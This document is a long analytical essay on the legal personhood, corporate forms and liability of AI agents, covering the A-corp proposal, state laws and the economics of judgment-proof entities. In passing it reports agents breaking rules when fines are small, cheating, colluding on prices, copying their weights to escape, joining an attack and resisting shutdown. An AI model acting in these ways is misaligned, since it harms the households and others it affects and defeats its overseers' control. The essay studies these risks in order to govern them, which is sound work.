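A legislature could also make AI systems legal persons directly, without these devices. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider doing so in the long run for the most sophisticated robots, which would become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause" (quoted in Chesterman). In 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics signed an open letter opposing the idea. They thought it overestimated what robots could do and would let manufacturers avoid responsibility. The Commission didn't adopt the proposal, and in October 2020 the Parliament called for the law to make clear that AI systems have no legal personality.

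Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the main objection in 2017, arguing that people would use electronic persons as shields by arranging for a robot with little money to bear the liability. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (Ning and Ding, 2026) calls this "responsibility laundering". Something similar happened with the International Tin Council, an organisation of governments with its own legal personality, which ran out of money in 1985. Its creditors sued the governments, but in 1989 the House of Lords held that the governments didn't owe the Council's debts.

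Chesterman agrees that personality would give people a reason to transfer risk to AI systems, but thinks writers often overstate the gaps in existing liability. A system with duties but no property could not pay damages. If a central fund paid them instead, the arrangement would be compulsory insurance, and personality "a mere formality". Chesterman also doubts that fines would deter an AI system unless its programming sought economic gain. A court that fines a company is trying to influence its human managers. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) gives the familiar reply that an agent with goals would want to keep the means to pursue them, but concedes that nobody yet knows when threatening to take those means away would deter it.

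The shield argument is weaker if legal personality adds a defendant without removing one. A legislature could make each agent liable up to the value of a fund and keep P and D liable as before. The households could then collect from whichever defendant had money. But the agent's legal status would help the households only if its fund held money that P's other creditors couldn't reach, and a digital peculium could protect money that way without personhood.

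Alexander and colleagues think that much of this debate confuses fictional personhood with legal identity. Lawmakers create fictional personhood, such as that of companies, to organise liability between other people. Even when a legislature makes a river a legal person, they argue, the person is really an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river. Humans have legal identity, which a state recognises by registering their birth and ends by registering their death. It automatically brings basic rights, including the right to life and freedom from slavery. Alexander and colleagues maintain that nothing can be both kinds of person. They tentatively favour legal identity over fictional personhood for some advanced future systems, because they think it would keep the law more coherent.

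If P's agents were fictional persons, a court could dissolve all 1,000 and distribute their money. If they instead had legal identity, P could not own them or delete them at will, and a court would have to give each one a hearing before stopping it, which would make it much harder to halt the other 960 instances. Since every exact copy would deserve the same status, anyone with D's weights could create as many holders of basic rights as they had machines to run.

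Ning and Ding would grant personhood by degrees, depending on how deeply a system takes part in computing, the physical world, social life and independent thinking. Confined systems such as factory robots would remain under product liability, while the most integrated agents would get limited personhood.

Nadia Banteka, a law professor at Florida State University, would give AI systems fewer rights and duties of their own as they become more autonomous. She thinks that if greater autonomy brought fuller personhood, developers would get more protection from liability as their systems became harder to control. *Examining Batenka's Legal Personhood Framework for Models*, a post that misspells her name, gives an example in which a developer would not be liable if its model only told a user how to disable the local power grid, but would be liable if a more autonomous model disabled the grid itself.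 The developer therefore has a reason to test the more autonomous model more thoroughly.

The post's main criticism is that the proposal leaves open who pays once no one can control a model, or its developer is bankrupt or unknown. Published weights add another difficulty, because D may release a model that can do little by itself, and P may then let it work unsupervised. Banteka's scale would give the right incentive only if the extra liability went to P, or to S if S's retraining made the model more autonomous.

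### State laws that deny AI personhood

Several American states have tried to settle in advance whether software can be a legal person. Idaho was first, with a 2022 law that says "artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) reports that the law's sponsor had warned colleagues about orangutans with rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. According to the text in *Idaho Legislation*, the law protects only companies that Idaho recognised before 1 July 2022. If this means individual companies and not kinds of company, newer ones have no express protection. That matters little for an ordinary firm but might matter for one that software controls. Liebman cites the legal scholar Linda Halsey, who wants Idaho to repeal the ban on AI personhood because it conflicts with the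 personhood of companies run by AI.

Utah's 2024 law forbids courts and other government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI. It defines personhood to include the rights and obligations "of a person other than an individual" (Utah Legislature, 2024), so a Utah court can't give an agent even the status of a company. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, challenged the law in court, arguing in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) that it was vague and unconstitutional.

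Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines from the definition of "person" in the state's code. The House passed it by 93 votes to 2, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) lists reports of AI systems as chief executives and candidates for office among the sponsors' reasons. Tennessee still allows programs to manage a registered DAO. The two laws are compatible because the DAO is the person and the program only runs it.

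According to Liebman's more precise account, North Dakota legislators removed the ban on AI personhood from their bill before it passed in 2023, leaving only a general definition of "person", although AI Frontiers counts the state as a fourth with a ban. Since 2022, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills of this kind. Oklahoma's passed the House but stalled in the Senate, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that a Kentucky legislator announced a bill in September that would also stop people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability.

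None of the four laws changes what the households could collect. P's agents were not persons before, and P's subsidiaries remain persons because they are companies. AI Frontiers points out that the laws don't address whether a company can be run by something that is not a person. The laws block the version of Bayern's device in which the software becomes a member of the LLC, but the memberless version doesn't require the software to have any legal status.

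Ohio's House Bill 469 would go much further. It would prevent an AI system from owning property or serving as a company's officer, director or manager, and would void any such appointment (Strohacker 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). An agent could then no longer run an LLC in its own right. Users and owners would be responsible for harm that AI systems cause. The bill's definition of an owner includes any legal person that creates, deploys or operates a system, which might cover D as well as P. But it would also cover a subsidiary with $2,000, so P could still try to make each small company the owner of one instance.

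The bill would also let a victim reach a parent company by showing that someone deliberately underfunded an AI subsidiary to avoid paying damages. This is close to what Judge Keating wanted for the taxi companies. The households could reach P's full $3 million if they proved this intention, or if they showed that P controlled decisions about the agents' risks while using layers of companies to protect itself. Legislators introduced the bill in September 2025. By November 2026, Ohio still had no substantial AI rules and was unlikely to pass any before the year ended, according to *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026).

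## A company form designed for AI agents

Ohio's bill would stop AI systems from running companies, whereas Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company that AI agents would run and humans would own, called an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. An A-corp would be a legal person like any other company. They designed it to supply both thin identity (a link to a human) and thick identity (a grouping by goals).

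### Owners, keys and tokens

The humans who form an A-corp would have to disclose that they own it, and a sale of the company would take effect only once the sale was recorded publicly. Each company would have a number, like a passport number, because names are easy to confuse.

The owner gives one AI agent, the manager, a master key, which is a secret code that lets software sign messages in a way others can verify. Whoever holds the key can spend the company's money, make contracts for it and settle its lawsuits. The manager can issue tokens with narrower powers and cancel them at any time. If it starts seventeen copies of itself to fix a household's internet connection, it might let one copy read the network settings but not change them, and let another spend up to $100.

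An ordinary employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee acted outside the job. Arbel and colleagues would not let an A-corp argue this about a helper. Any act signed with the company's credentials would be the company's act, because the law would recognise no unit smaller than the company. A court would therefore not have to count the helpers or decide whether a helper that acted one day still existed the next. On a strict reading, the company would also be liable if someone stole its master key and used it to commit fraud.

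### One purchase, from token to owner

Suppose deployer P moves its 1,000 instances and their $2 million into an A-corp whose registered owners are P's shareholders. One instance then orders an $80 backup drive for a household.

1. The manager has given the instance a token for purchases of up to $100 before midnight, and the instance signs the order with it.
2. The shop's software looks the company up in a national registry, which lists the public half of its key. Anyone can use the public half to check a signature, but not to make one.
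3. The software confirms the signature and checks the token's limits. An order for $120 would fail, like a card payment over the limit.
4. The shop now has a contract with the company. It doesn't need to know which model placed the order.
5. If the company doesn't pay, the shop can sue it. If investigators suspect a crime, they can trace the token to the master key, the key to the company and the company to its owners.

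The shop would not normally learn the owners' names, just as a merchant doesn't see everything a bank knows about a cardholder. The technology already exists, since web browsers check websites' identities in much the same way billions of times a day.

Damage would be harder to trace than a purchase. An instance can wipe a household's photographs without signing anything, and Arbel and colleagues hold that the company has legally done nothing unless the agent used a valid credential. Taken literally, this rule would reward agents for leaving harmful acts unsigned. Household devices could refuse any command without a token, which would also create a record for a court. But an agent that broke in would bypass that check, so a legislature would need to make the company liable for everything its agents do, signed or not.

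### Why the company might act as one agent

A company with a single owner could still contain agents with conflicting goals. Arbel and colleagues argue that these companies would sort themselves out, in five steps:

1. An agent needs resources to pursue any goal. Above all it needs computing power, because it can't run without it.
2. The company holds those resources, so a court can make its agents' goals harder to reach by taking the company's money or dissolving it.
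3. A manager that shares full control with an agent whose goals differ could lose everything, and no court would reverse what that agent signed. It will therefore share full control only with agents that have the same goals, and give the others narrow tokens.
4. Some managers will choose badly. Their agents will spend the company's money on competing projects until it runs out.
5. The companies that survive will each pursue a coherent set of goals. They will avoid doing harm when the damages would cost them more than they stood to gain.

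If this is right, nobody outside the company needs to know how many agents it contains or what each of them wants.

To illustrate the third step, they imagine two agents that run on the same model, one told to book its user a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul agent holds the key, it might let the Copenhagen agent only research taxi prices at first, then give it more power as trust grew. It could also pay agents with different goals by letting them spend a little of the company's money on their own projects.

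### Copies, forks and escaped weights

A copy of an agent would own nothing. The original could give it a token, but the original could not then use any money the copy spent. Arbel and colleagues think this cost would discourage reckless copying.

| What happens | What the new version can spend | Who is liable for it |
|---|---|---|
| The manager starts a copy as a helper | Whatever its token allows | The same company |
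| P retrains its own agents | The company's money, as before | The same company |
| Stranger S retrains the published weights and registers a company | Whatever S puts into that company | S's company |
| An agent secretly copies its weights to an outside server | Nothing, unless it earns or steals money | Nobody, until someone traces it |

The form deals well with forks, because liability follows the company and not the weights.

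Exact copies are harder to control because a full copy of a running agent includes its memory. If the master key is in that memory, the copy can spend the company's money without permission. The key would therefore have to stay in separate hardware that signs messages for the manager but never reveals the key.

Arbel and colleagues compare weights in a hidden folder to DNA in a test tube, since neither does anything by itself. They expect sellers of computing power to prefer customers they can sue, which would make it hard for an escaped agent to buy any. But the small models that Zhou and Freeman expect to spread across household devices may not need to buy it, because they would use other people's machines for free. Control over money is therefore better at restraining large models, which need expensive hardware, than small ones.

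### Do agents respond to losing money?

Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents don't by default value money or freedom, so it is unclear how fines or imprisonment would deter them. Developers could try to make agents value these things, but Kolt warns that this might backfire. An agent that wanted its own money might compete with its principal, and one that valued its freedom might resist being shut down.

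Arbel and colleagues reply that an agent only has to recognise that it can't finish its task without money, and that they are not attributing fear or desire to machines. They note that even *E. coli* bacteria swim towards nutrients and away from toxins. They have also built an online simulation in which sceptics can watch language models respond to changing legal penalties.

Recent experiments give them partial support. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models choose a printer toner supplier for a company. A state regulation required an environmental certificate, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. Any fine would fall on the company whose money the agent was spending, as it would in an A-corp.

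When told that the rule was a requirement, with no mention of a fine, Google's Gemini 3 Flash obeyed it every time. When also told that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it obeyed only 34 percent of the time. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, it obeyed every time again. Breaking the rule saved $2,400, so doing so was profitable on average in the second case but not in the third. The model evidently could weigh a penalty, but an agent that cared only about money would also have broken the rule when no fine was mentioned. The small fine seems to have led the model to treat breaking the rule as a possible expense rather than as forbidden.

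By contrast, Qwen 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B obeyed every time, with or without the small fine. Across all combinations of wording and fines, the models' compliance rates ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 percent. When the rule was worded less firmly and enforcement was weak, news that another company had been fined raised compliance by xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast from 8 to 92 percent. Under the same conditions, but with an urgent deadline instead of that news, no model obeyed more than 9 percent of the time. None of the twelve was a leading model when the results appeared, and stronger models may calculate better.

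*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) also found large differences in how often models cheated on tasks. A cue meant to deter cheating had no effect on DeepSeek and Qwen, although they had cited deterrence most often when refusing to cheat in hypothetical cases. The same cue cut cheating by Kimi K3 from 95 to 43 percent.

Actual fines don't always work either. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a language model acting as a warden fined competing sellers' agents to discourage price collusion. The fines generally had little effect, perhaps because they came to only a few percent of profits. The paper notes that other researchers got better results in a game where sellers choose quantities instead of prices. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that letting models punish one another made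 them cooperate less. The cost of the punishment caused this, whether the instructions called it a "fee" or a "punishment".

Penalties worked much better in an experiment described in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026), where collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty rose. Those agents were simple pricing programs that learned by trial and error, so each penalty changed how they behaved next time. A fine on an A-corp would not retrain its manager, so it would change the manager's behavior only if somebody retrained the manager or the manager anticipated the fine.

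A penalty may also come too late to deter an agent. A lawsuit may take years, but an agent's task may end tonight, and an agent with no plans beyond that loses nothing if its company goes bankrupt next year. Quickly freezing the company's accounts would be a better deterrent than eventual damages.

The tokens may therefore be more useful than the penalties. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* suggests that safeguards may need to be part of an agent's environment instead of its instructions. A token that doesn't permit file deletion could stop even an instance that doesn't care about money from deleting files, provided the household's devices enforce the token's limits.

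### Knowing what copies want

A manager can share control safely only if it knows other agents' goals. Arbel and colleagues think the manager might examine its own goals and infer that an exact copy has the same ones. Even so, the copy could be a rival if the manager's goal is to be the one that helps the user, because the copy might help the user first. The inference is much weaker for a copy with different instructions, and it tells the manager little about another company's model.

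They cite experiments in which models accurately described the processes behind their own decisions. But the models in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* did not reliably predict their own cheating, even though the questions were hypothetical and gave them nothing to hide. Another difficulty is that, in Hao and Ho's work, retraining changed whether a model regarded a copy as itself.

Even a manager that chose perfectly might not have protected the households. The 40 instances that wiped data may have shared all the manager's goals but had a flaw. If the manager ran on the same weights, it might have had the same flaw and given them permission to delete files.

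Arbel and colleagues rely on bankruptcy to remove badly run companies. They also expect developers to build better managers and users to learn which models to trust. Copying could speed up this process, because an owner can duplicate a successful company's software overnight, while human firms struggle to imitate each other's habits. But they describe a long-run equilibrium and don't estimate how long reaching it would take. Lessons from one generation of models may not apply to the next, and other people bear some of the losses when a company fails. A company can also prosper by harming strangers who never find out whom to sue.

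The human owner may also disrupt the process. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an owner who dislikes the agents' goals could take all the money as dividends and close the company. They think an owner might prefer to let successful agents spend some of the money as a salary. Otherwise a manager would have a reason to hide money from its owner, which is similar to the conflict Kolt predicts.

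### Limited liability

Arbel and colleagues would give the owners limited liability, for two reasons. First, courts can already hold people liable, including by veil piercing, if they were careless, gave harmful instructions or abused the company form. Making owners pay for harm they could not realistically have prevented would seem unfair and would not deter anything. Second, limited liability would encourage people to register their agents. Owners would also welcome a way to let an agent spend money without giving it access to all their assets.

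The argument about deterrence is incomplete, because an owner who may be unable to prevent a particular deletion can still decide whether to run 1,000 agents, what permissions to give them and how much insurance to buy. The argument about encouraging registration would no longer apply once registration became compulsory. Arbel and colleagues would consider unlimited liability if experience showed that it was necessary.

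In the worked example, the A-corp would leave the households with $2 million towards a $5 million loss, as a single subsidiary would, unless P was liable in its own right. The company would also be judgment-proof, so it would have too little reason to prevent large accidents. Arbel and colleagues promise to address catastrophic harms of this kind but never do so in their chapter on objections. They expect customers in high-stakes deals to avoid companies with too little money. That would not help people who never chose to deal with the company. Protecting them would require a minimum level of capital or compulsory insurance.

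### What registration would require

Some customers would insist on dealing with registered agents, but Arbel and colleagues give four reasons why this would not be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it. Some agents will present false credentials. Some businesses, such as those selling illegal goods, prefer anonymous customers, and others would rather not check because it costs money.

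They therefore think registration should eventually be compulsory for any agent that takes significant actions in public. Businesses would also have to check agents' credentials, and those that failed to could share liability for the harm. Unregistered agents would lose access to the legitimate financial system, and anyone who presented false credentials could face civil or criminal penalties. A lighter version would cover only areas such as finance, healthcare, critical infrastructure and driving. People acting for themselves would face no new checks.

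Deployers would have the most to do. They would have to form the company, disclose its owners, fund it, keep its money separate from their own and protect the master key. In return, they would get limited liability and agents that other businesses were willing to deal with.

Counterparties would need software to check signatures and permissions. The most important counterparties would be firms that sell computing power, because an agent that can't rent a server has trouble running. These firms would lose customers by checking, so they would have little reason to check carefully unless they risked sharing liability.

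Developers would remain liable for careless training. Arbel and colleagues suggest that developers could train agents in simulated A-corps to teach them to protect a company's assets. A developer that kept its weights closed would be selling a service to other people's agents, so it might have to check those agents' registration. D would avoid that duty by publishing its weights, because the people who download them don't need its services.

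### Starting again under a new name

A sanctioned agent could copy itself and register a new company. Leibo and colleagues describe phoenix companies, which work in much the same way, and argue that lawmakers must make it artificially hard for agents to change identity. A register could require a large deposit for each identity and record which agent created which. It could put new agents from a sanctioned operator on probation or refuse to register them. Other agents might also refuse to supervise or work with a sanctioned agent's descendants, for fear of sharing the next penalty.

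In a footnote, Arbel and colleagues address a related worry, that agents will create a separate company for every instance. They say the costs of registration and capital would discourage this, and that so many companies would be awkward to run. They point out that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. They also promise a reply about criminals who switch identities, but their chapter on objections does not contain one.

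The cost argument is weaker for capital than for fees, because an owner who puts money into a company still has it. Suppose a court suspends P's A-corp for ten days, which costs $1 million in lost income. P's shareholders could borrow another $2 million at 5 percent a year, put it in a second company and run copies of the agents there. The interest for ten days would be less than $3,000. The need for capital would stop them only if the court had frozen the first $2 million and nobody would lend them more.

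The requirement to disclose owners would be a better obstacle. A registrar could see that the same people owned both companies and extend the suspension to the new one. An agent acting alone could not register a company without finding a human willing to be named as its owner. Leibo and colleagues worry about a market of this kind, in which poor people sell their credentials to AI systems. If the new company used a borrowed name and its agents started afresh from D's weights, the register would show no connection between the two companies.

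Human ownership would help with the instance that outlives P. If that instance belonged to an A-corp, P's shareholders would still own the A-corp after P was dissolved, and the households would know where to send a claim. An unregistered instance would still have no owner.

### Sudden betrayal and concentrated power

Some safety researchers fear that an AI system will behave well only until it has enough power to misbehave, and an A-corp could help it become rich. Arbel and colleagues reply that the wealth would at least be visible, so courts could seize it. They add that agents with a lawful way to pursue their goals would have less to gain from breaking the law. Other A-corps that benefited from trade would have a reason to oppose a dangerous A-corp, and humans could use the tools that managers developed to monitor their helpers.

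These replies work best for agents that are not yet strong enough to ignore a court. The Hugging Face incident also gives some reason to doubt that agents would restrain one another, since most of those active on the message board joined the attack. But these agents had no property to protect, and most ran on the same model.

Successful A-corps might also come to control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues respond that the profits from automation will go to someone in any case, possibly to a few AI developers. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, ban them from critical sectors, or let them grow only if they had good safety records. These measures would work only if legislatures remained willing and able to restrain A-corps. Rich companies have resisted such laws before, as Lord Campbell found with the railways in 1846.

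The historian Yuval Noah Harari has warned that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib accept that this could happen if the companies were anonymous. They argue that AI agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registration would let governments identify them and revoke their credentials.

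### Argentina's automated companies

Harari was responding to Argentina's president, Javier Milei, whose government sent Congress a bill on 29 May 2026 to allow "automated companies" run by AI agents. The bill had not become law by late September, when experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) said it would turn the country into a "laboratory of artificial impunity".

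Each company would have to include the word "Automatizada" in its name, and its assets could be used to pay for harm its agents caused. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Arbel and colleagues welcome that liability but object that the bill has no registry of keys and doesn't require owners to identify themselves. A victim might therefore not be able to tell which company's agents caused the harm.

The bill is also stricter than their proposal because it requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability (Stanciuc, 2026, *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*). If P had used such a company and put $2 million in it, the promoter would apparently owe the households the remaining $3 million. The households could collect it only if they identified the company and the promoter could pay, so P would have a reason to choose a promoter with very little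 money.

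## How splitting and shared flaws change the incentives of developers and deployers

A deployer who chooses a promoter with very little money exploits a weakness that economists have studied for decades. Ships, Roman funds and companies all have this weakness because each limits how much a victim can recover.

### The judgment-proof model

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, considers someone who can make an accident less likely by spending more on care. Let x be the cost of care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, L the loss an accident causes, and K the property that victims can seize. Society does best when

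x + p(x) · L

is as small as possible. Under strict liability, the owner instead minimises

x + p(x) · min(L, K),

because it can't lose more than K. The two goals coincide if K is at least as large as L. Otherwise the owner spends too little.

In the worked example, the 40 faulty instances held $80,000 in total and caused a $5 million loss. Cutting the risk of that accident by one percentage point is worth $50,000 to society, but it is worth $800 to deployer P if the households can take only the money in those 40 accounts.

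Suppose P starts with a 10 percent risk and can remove it one percentage point at a time through narrower permissions, more testing and more human checks. The first point costs $4,500 to remove, the second $9,000, and so on up to $45,000 for the tenth. Removing all ten would be best for society, since removing each point is worth $50,000.

| What the households can seize | Points P removes | Risk that remains | Average loss left with the households |
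|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | None | 10% | $492,000 |
| $2 million | 4 | 6% | $180,000 |
| $3 million | 6 | 4% | $80,000 |
| $5 million or more | 10 | None | None |

Having little to lose also makes P too willing to run the agents at all. With $80,000 at stake, a 10 percent risk costs P an average of $8,000. P would therefore run the agents for a profit of $10,000, even though they would cause an average of $500,000 in damage.

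Shavell finds that fault liability makes poor defendants more careful than strict liability does. Suppose a $100,000 check would cut the risk of an accident from 10 to 4 percent, and courts would consider any deployer that skipped it careless. Under strict liability, a deployer with $1.5 million at stake would save an average of $90,000 by running the check, which is less than the check costs, so it would skip it. Under fault liability it would save $150,000, because a careful deployer owes nothing even if an accident happens. But the households would then bear the remaining 4 percent risk, and the deployer would have no reason to run fewer agents.

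### Companies that cost almost nothing to create

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank applies this kind of reasoning to AI in a November 2026 paper, which Solum (2026) presents in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*. Zucca treats legal personhood as a grant of limited liability and asks when it is compatible with efficient care. The paper's first result is that capital requirements become ineffective if they apply to each entity separately, because an owner can create new entities at almost no cost.

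If a law required $2,000 of capital for every instance a company runs, P could comply either by putting all 1,000 instances and $2 million in one company or by forming 1,000 companies with one instance and $2,000 each. The total capital would be the same, but splitting would again leave the households with only $80,000. Shipowners and taxi owners have also split their assets among companies this way, though ships and taxis cost much more than instances.

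Setting the same minimum for every company would make owning many companies more expensive. If the minimum were $10,000, P's $2 million would be enough for 200 companies with five instances each. But if the 40 faulty instances were in 40 different companies, the households could still collect only $400,000, or 8 percent of their loss. Zucca likewise finds that entities with a few units each preserve most of the protection. A much higher minimum would discourage splitting, but it would also keep out small firms that want only one company.

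### When every copy fails at once

Insurers can cover many small risks cheaply because the losses rarely happen at the same time. Agents that run on the same weights may all have the same flaw, which could cause many losses at once and make the agents harder to insure cheaply.

Suppose 1,000 entities each have a 1 percent chance per year of causing a $100,000 loss, and they share a $2 million fund that they top up every year. Their total losses average $1 million a year, whether they fail independently or all together.

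| | Independent failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| A typical year | About 10 entities fail, costing $1 million | Nothing happens |
| The worst year in a hundred | About 18 fail, costing $1.8 million | All 1,000 fail, costing $100 million |
| What the fund pays victims | Everything, in more than 99 percent of years | 2 cents on the dollar |

If failures are independent, more than 20 entities would fail in fewer than one year in 500. A premium of about $1,000 per entity, plus costs and a modest reserve, would pay nearly every claim. If the entities share a flaw that makes them fail together, the fair premium is the same, but someone must have $100 million available in the year they fail.

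Real agents would probably fall between these extremes. All of P's instances had the flaw, but only 40 wiped data, perhaps because the others never received a task that triggered it. Nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face test ran on the same model, yet most did not join the attack.

Zucca concludes that when deployers share a model's failures, the developer's incentives matter most, rather than the deployers'. Suppose 100 firms like P run developer D's weights, and a single flaw leads each firm to cause $5 million in losses, or $500 million in total. If each firm has $3 million, victims can collect $300 million from the firms and will lose the other $200 million unless D pays. Only D's testing would protect the customers of all 100 firms.

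Zucca compares this arrangement to a securitisation, in which a lender bundles its loans and sells the right to the repayments. The lender may take less care over whom it lends to, because investors will bear the losses. D is like the lender because it creates the risk and passes it on. The harmed households resemble investors with senior claims, who are paid first. But investors can demand a lower price for a riskier bundle, while the households never agreed to take any risk and can't charge for it.

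Regulators require the originator of a securitisation to keep at least 5 percent of the risk. Zucca notes that this rule has a different purpose, but uses it to show how much more a developer would have to bear. To have an incentive to take efficient care, the developer would have to bear nearly all of the loss that deployers can't pay. If nobody can observe the developer's safety work, the developer would have to bear all the harm its defects cause.

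| What D must pay after the shared failure | Amount | What removing one percentage point of risk is worth to D |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 |
| 5 percent of what deployers can't pay | $10 million | $100,000 |
| Everything deployers can't pay | $200 million | $2 million |
| The full harm | $500 million | $5 million |

Removing that percentage point is worth $5 million to society. If deployers could see how well D had tested its model, they would pay more for one less likely to cost them $3 million each, so D might invest enough in testing without bearing the full harm. But D earns nothing from testing if they can't see this. Publishing the weights also weakens this incentive, because deployers can download them for free however well D tested the model.

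According to Zucca, developers currently bear only a small fraction of the harm their defects cause. The new EU product liability rules could make D liable for much more when an agent damages private homes, but not when it damages other businesses. A legal duty also has little effect on a developer that can't pay. If D had only $10 million left, reducing the risk by one percentage point would save it at most $100,000 in expected liability, even if it owed the full $500 million. D would then also be judgment-proof, which is why Zucca wants developers to hold capital.

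### The failure that a capital rule ignores

A legislature might borrow its capital requirement from insurance regulation. European rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to have a 99.5 percent chance of surviving the coming year.

Suppose a shared flaw has a 0.4 percent chance per year of causing a $100 million loss, and there is no other risk. The chance of no loss in a given year is 99.6 percent, so the developer meets the 99.5 percent standard with no capital, even though the average loss is $400,000 a year. If the chance of a loss were 0.6 percent, the same standard would require $100 million in capital.

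A developer slightly above the threshold would have a strong reason to get below it, because cutting the risk from 0.6 to 0.4 percent would free $100 million of capital. Eliminating the remaining 0.4 percent would prevent twice as much harm but free no more capital, and a developer without capital would have nothing to lose if the failure happened. Zucca therefore argues that legislators should judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by whether firms stay solvent.

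An insurance regulator wants to know how often a company will be unable to pay, and may accept a 0.4 percent chance. For liability, the size of the unpaid loss matters as much as the chance of it. A legislature could charge developers a fee based on the average loss, here $400,000 a year, so that every reduction in risk would lower the fee. But someone would first have to estimate the probability of a failure that had never happened.

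### What human firms did

Firms have long been able to split up risky work, so there is evidence about how they respond to liability. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied work that exposes employees to substances that may make them ill many years later. A large firm can avoid liability for these illnesses by handing the dangerous tasks to a small firm, which may no longer exist when the illness appears. They ran a regression on the entry of small firms into the American economy between 1967 and 1980 and concluded that the incentive to evade liability had increased the number of small corporations by roughly 20 percent.

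Later evidence is less clear. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares accidental pollution releases across American states as their liability laws changed. Strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes because they were partly sheltered from liability, but there were not necessarily more of them. The two studies looked at different hazards, and pollution is often easier to notice than a disease that takes decades to develop. The damage from agents that wipe data is also easy to notice, but P could dissolve itself within weeks.

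Oil shipping went the opposite way from what many people had predicted. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of crude off Alaska. The following year Congress increased federal liability for spills and let the states set their own rules, and 20 of the 23 coastal states put no limit on liability. Industry observers warned that the large oil companies would leave the work to small carriers with poorly maintained ships and little money.

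In *Liability and Organizational Choice*, Brooks (2002) used US Army Corps of Engineers records to see who operated the ships. The share of domestic crude oil shipments carried by about 20 large oil companies rose from 28.8 percent in 1989 to 62.2 percent in 1990, and stayed above 60 percent until the data ended in 1996. In Britain, which had not changed its law in this way, the amount that large companies carried by tanker rose by 12 percent in 1990 and soon fell back, compared with an increase of 114 percent in the United States.

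Brooks explains this with a simple model in which an oil company can ship its own oil or hire a carrier. An accident would cost 1,000, but the carrier has only 500 to lose, so it will take less care. If an accident happens, a court may make the oil company pay whatever the carrier can't. Hiring the carrier is worthwhile only if the chance of the court doing so is below 70 percent. If an accident would cost 2,000, the threshold falls to about 57 percent. Higher liability can therefore lead a company to do dangerous work itself, provided that courts are reasonably likely to hold it responsible even when it hires someone else.

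The abrupt jump in 1990 calls for some caution, because the large companies' share of the American tanker fleet hardly changed until 1993. Brooks attributes the delay to the cost of buying and selling ships. Many oil companies also moved their shipping into separate subsidiaries, often with unrelated names. They kept control of the work but tried to limit the assets a victim could claim, as P might do with its agents.

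The best evidence on subsidiaries comes from a change in the law that firms did not choose. American law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. Before 1998, some regional federal courts also made a parent company pay for its subsidiary's site if the parent controlled the subsidiary or was able to. Other courts required claimants to pierce the corporate veil, which means persuading the court to disregard the subsidiary's separate legal status. In 1998, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in *United States v. Bestfoods*, which gave parents in the regions that had used them much better protection from their subsidiaries' cleanup costs.

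Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two groups of regions before and after the decision. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. Plants whose parents had gained protection released 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste into the ground over the next five years than other plants. They also made 15 to 17 percent fewer changes to their production processes to prevent pollution. Output and employment did not change measurably, so the extra waste came from lower spending on prevention rather than higher production.

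The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries with weak finances, as the judgment-proof model predicts, because a parent's protection from liability matters only when its subsidiary can't pay. The increase was modest, but other environmental laws still applied to these plants, and most deployers of AI agents do not yet face comparable rules.

Other studies suggest that corporate groups arrange their subsidiaries with liability in mind. Belenzon, Lee and Patacconi (2023), in *Managing risk in corporate groups*, argue that groups can contain risk better by incorporating more units separately in countries where courts rarely hold parent companies liable. Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports that one extra layer of companies was associated with 39 percent more toxic emissions. The extra layer may not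 have caused the pollution, since companies with dirtier plants had more reason to add one.

### Reaching more property

If splitting makes owners careless, courts could combine liability across all entities under common control, as Zucca proposes. If P had 1,000 companies, all $2 million would then be at stake, and removing one percentage point of risk would be worth $20,000 to P instead of $800. Combining liability would also make further splitting pointless, but it would not address a flaw shared by 100 deployers with different owners.

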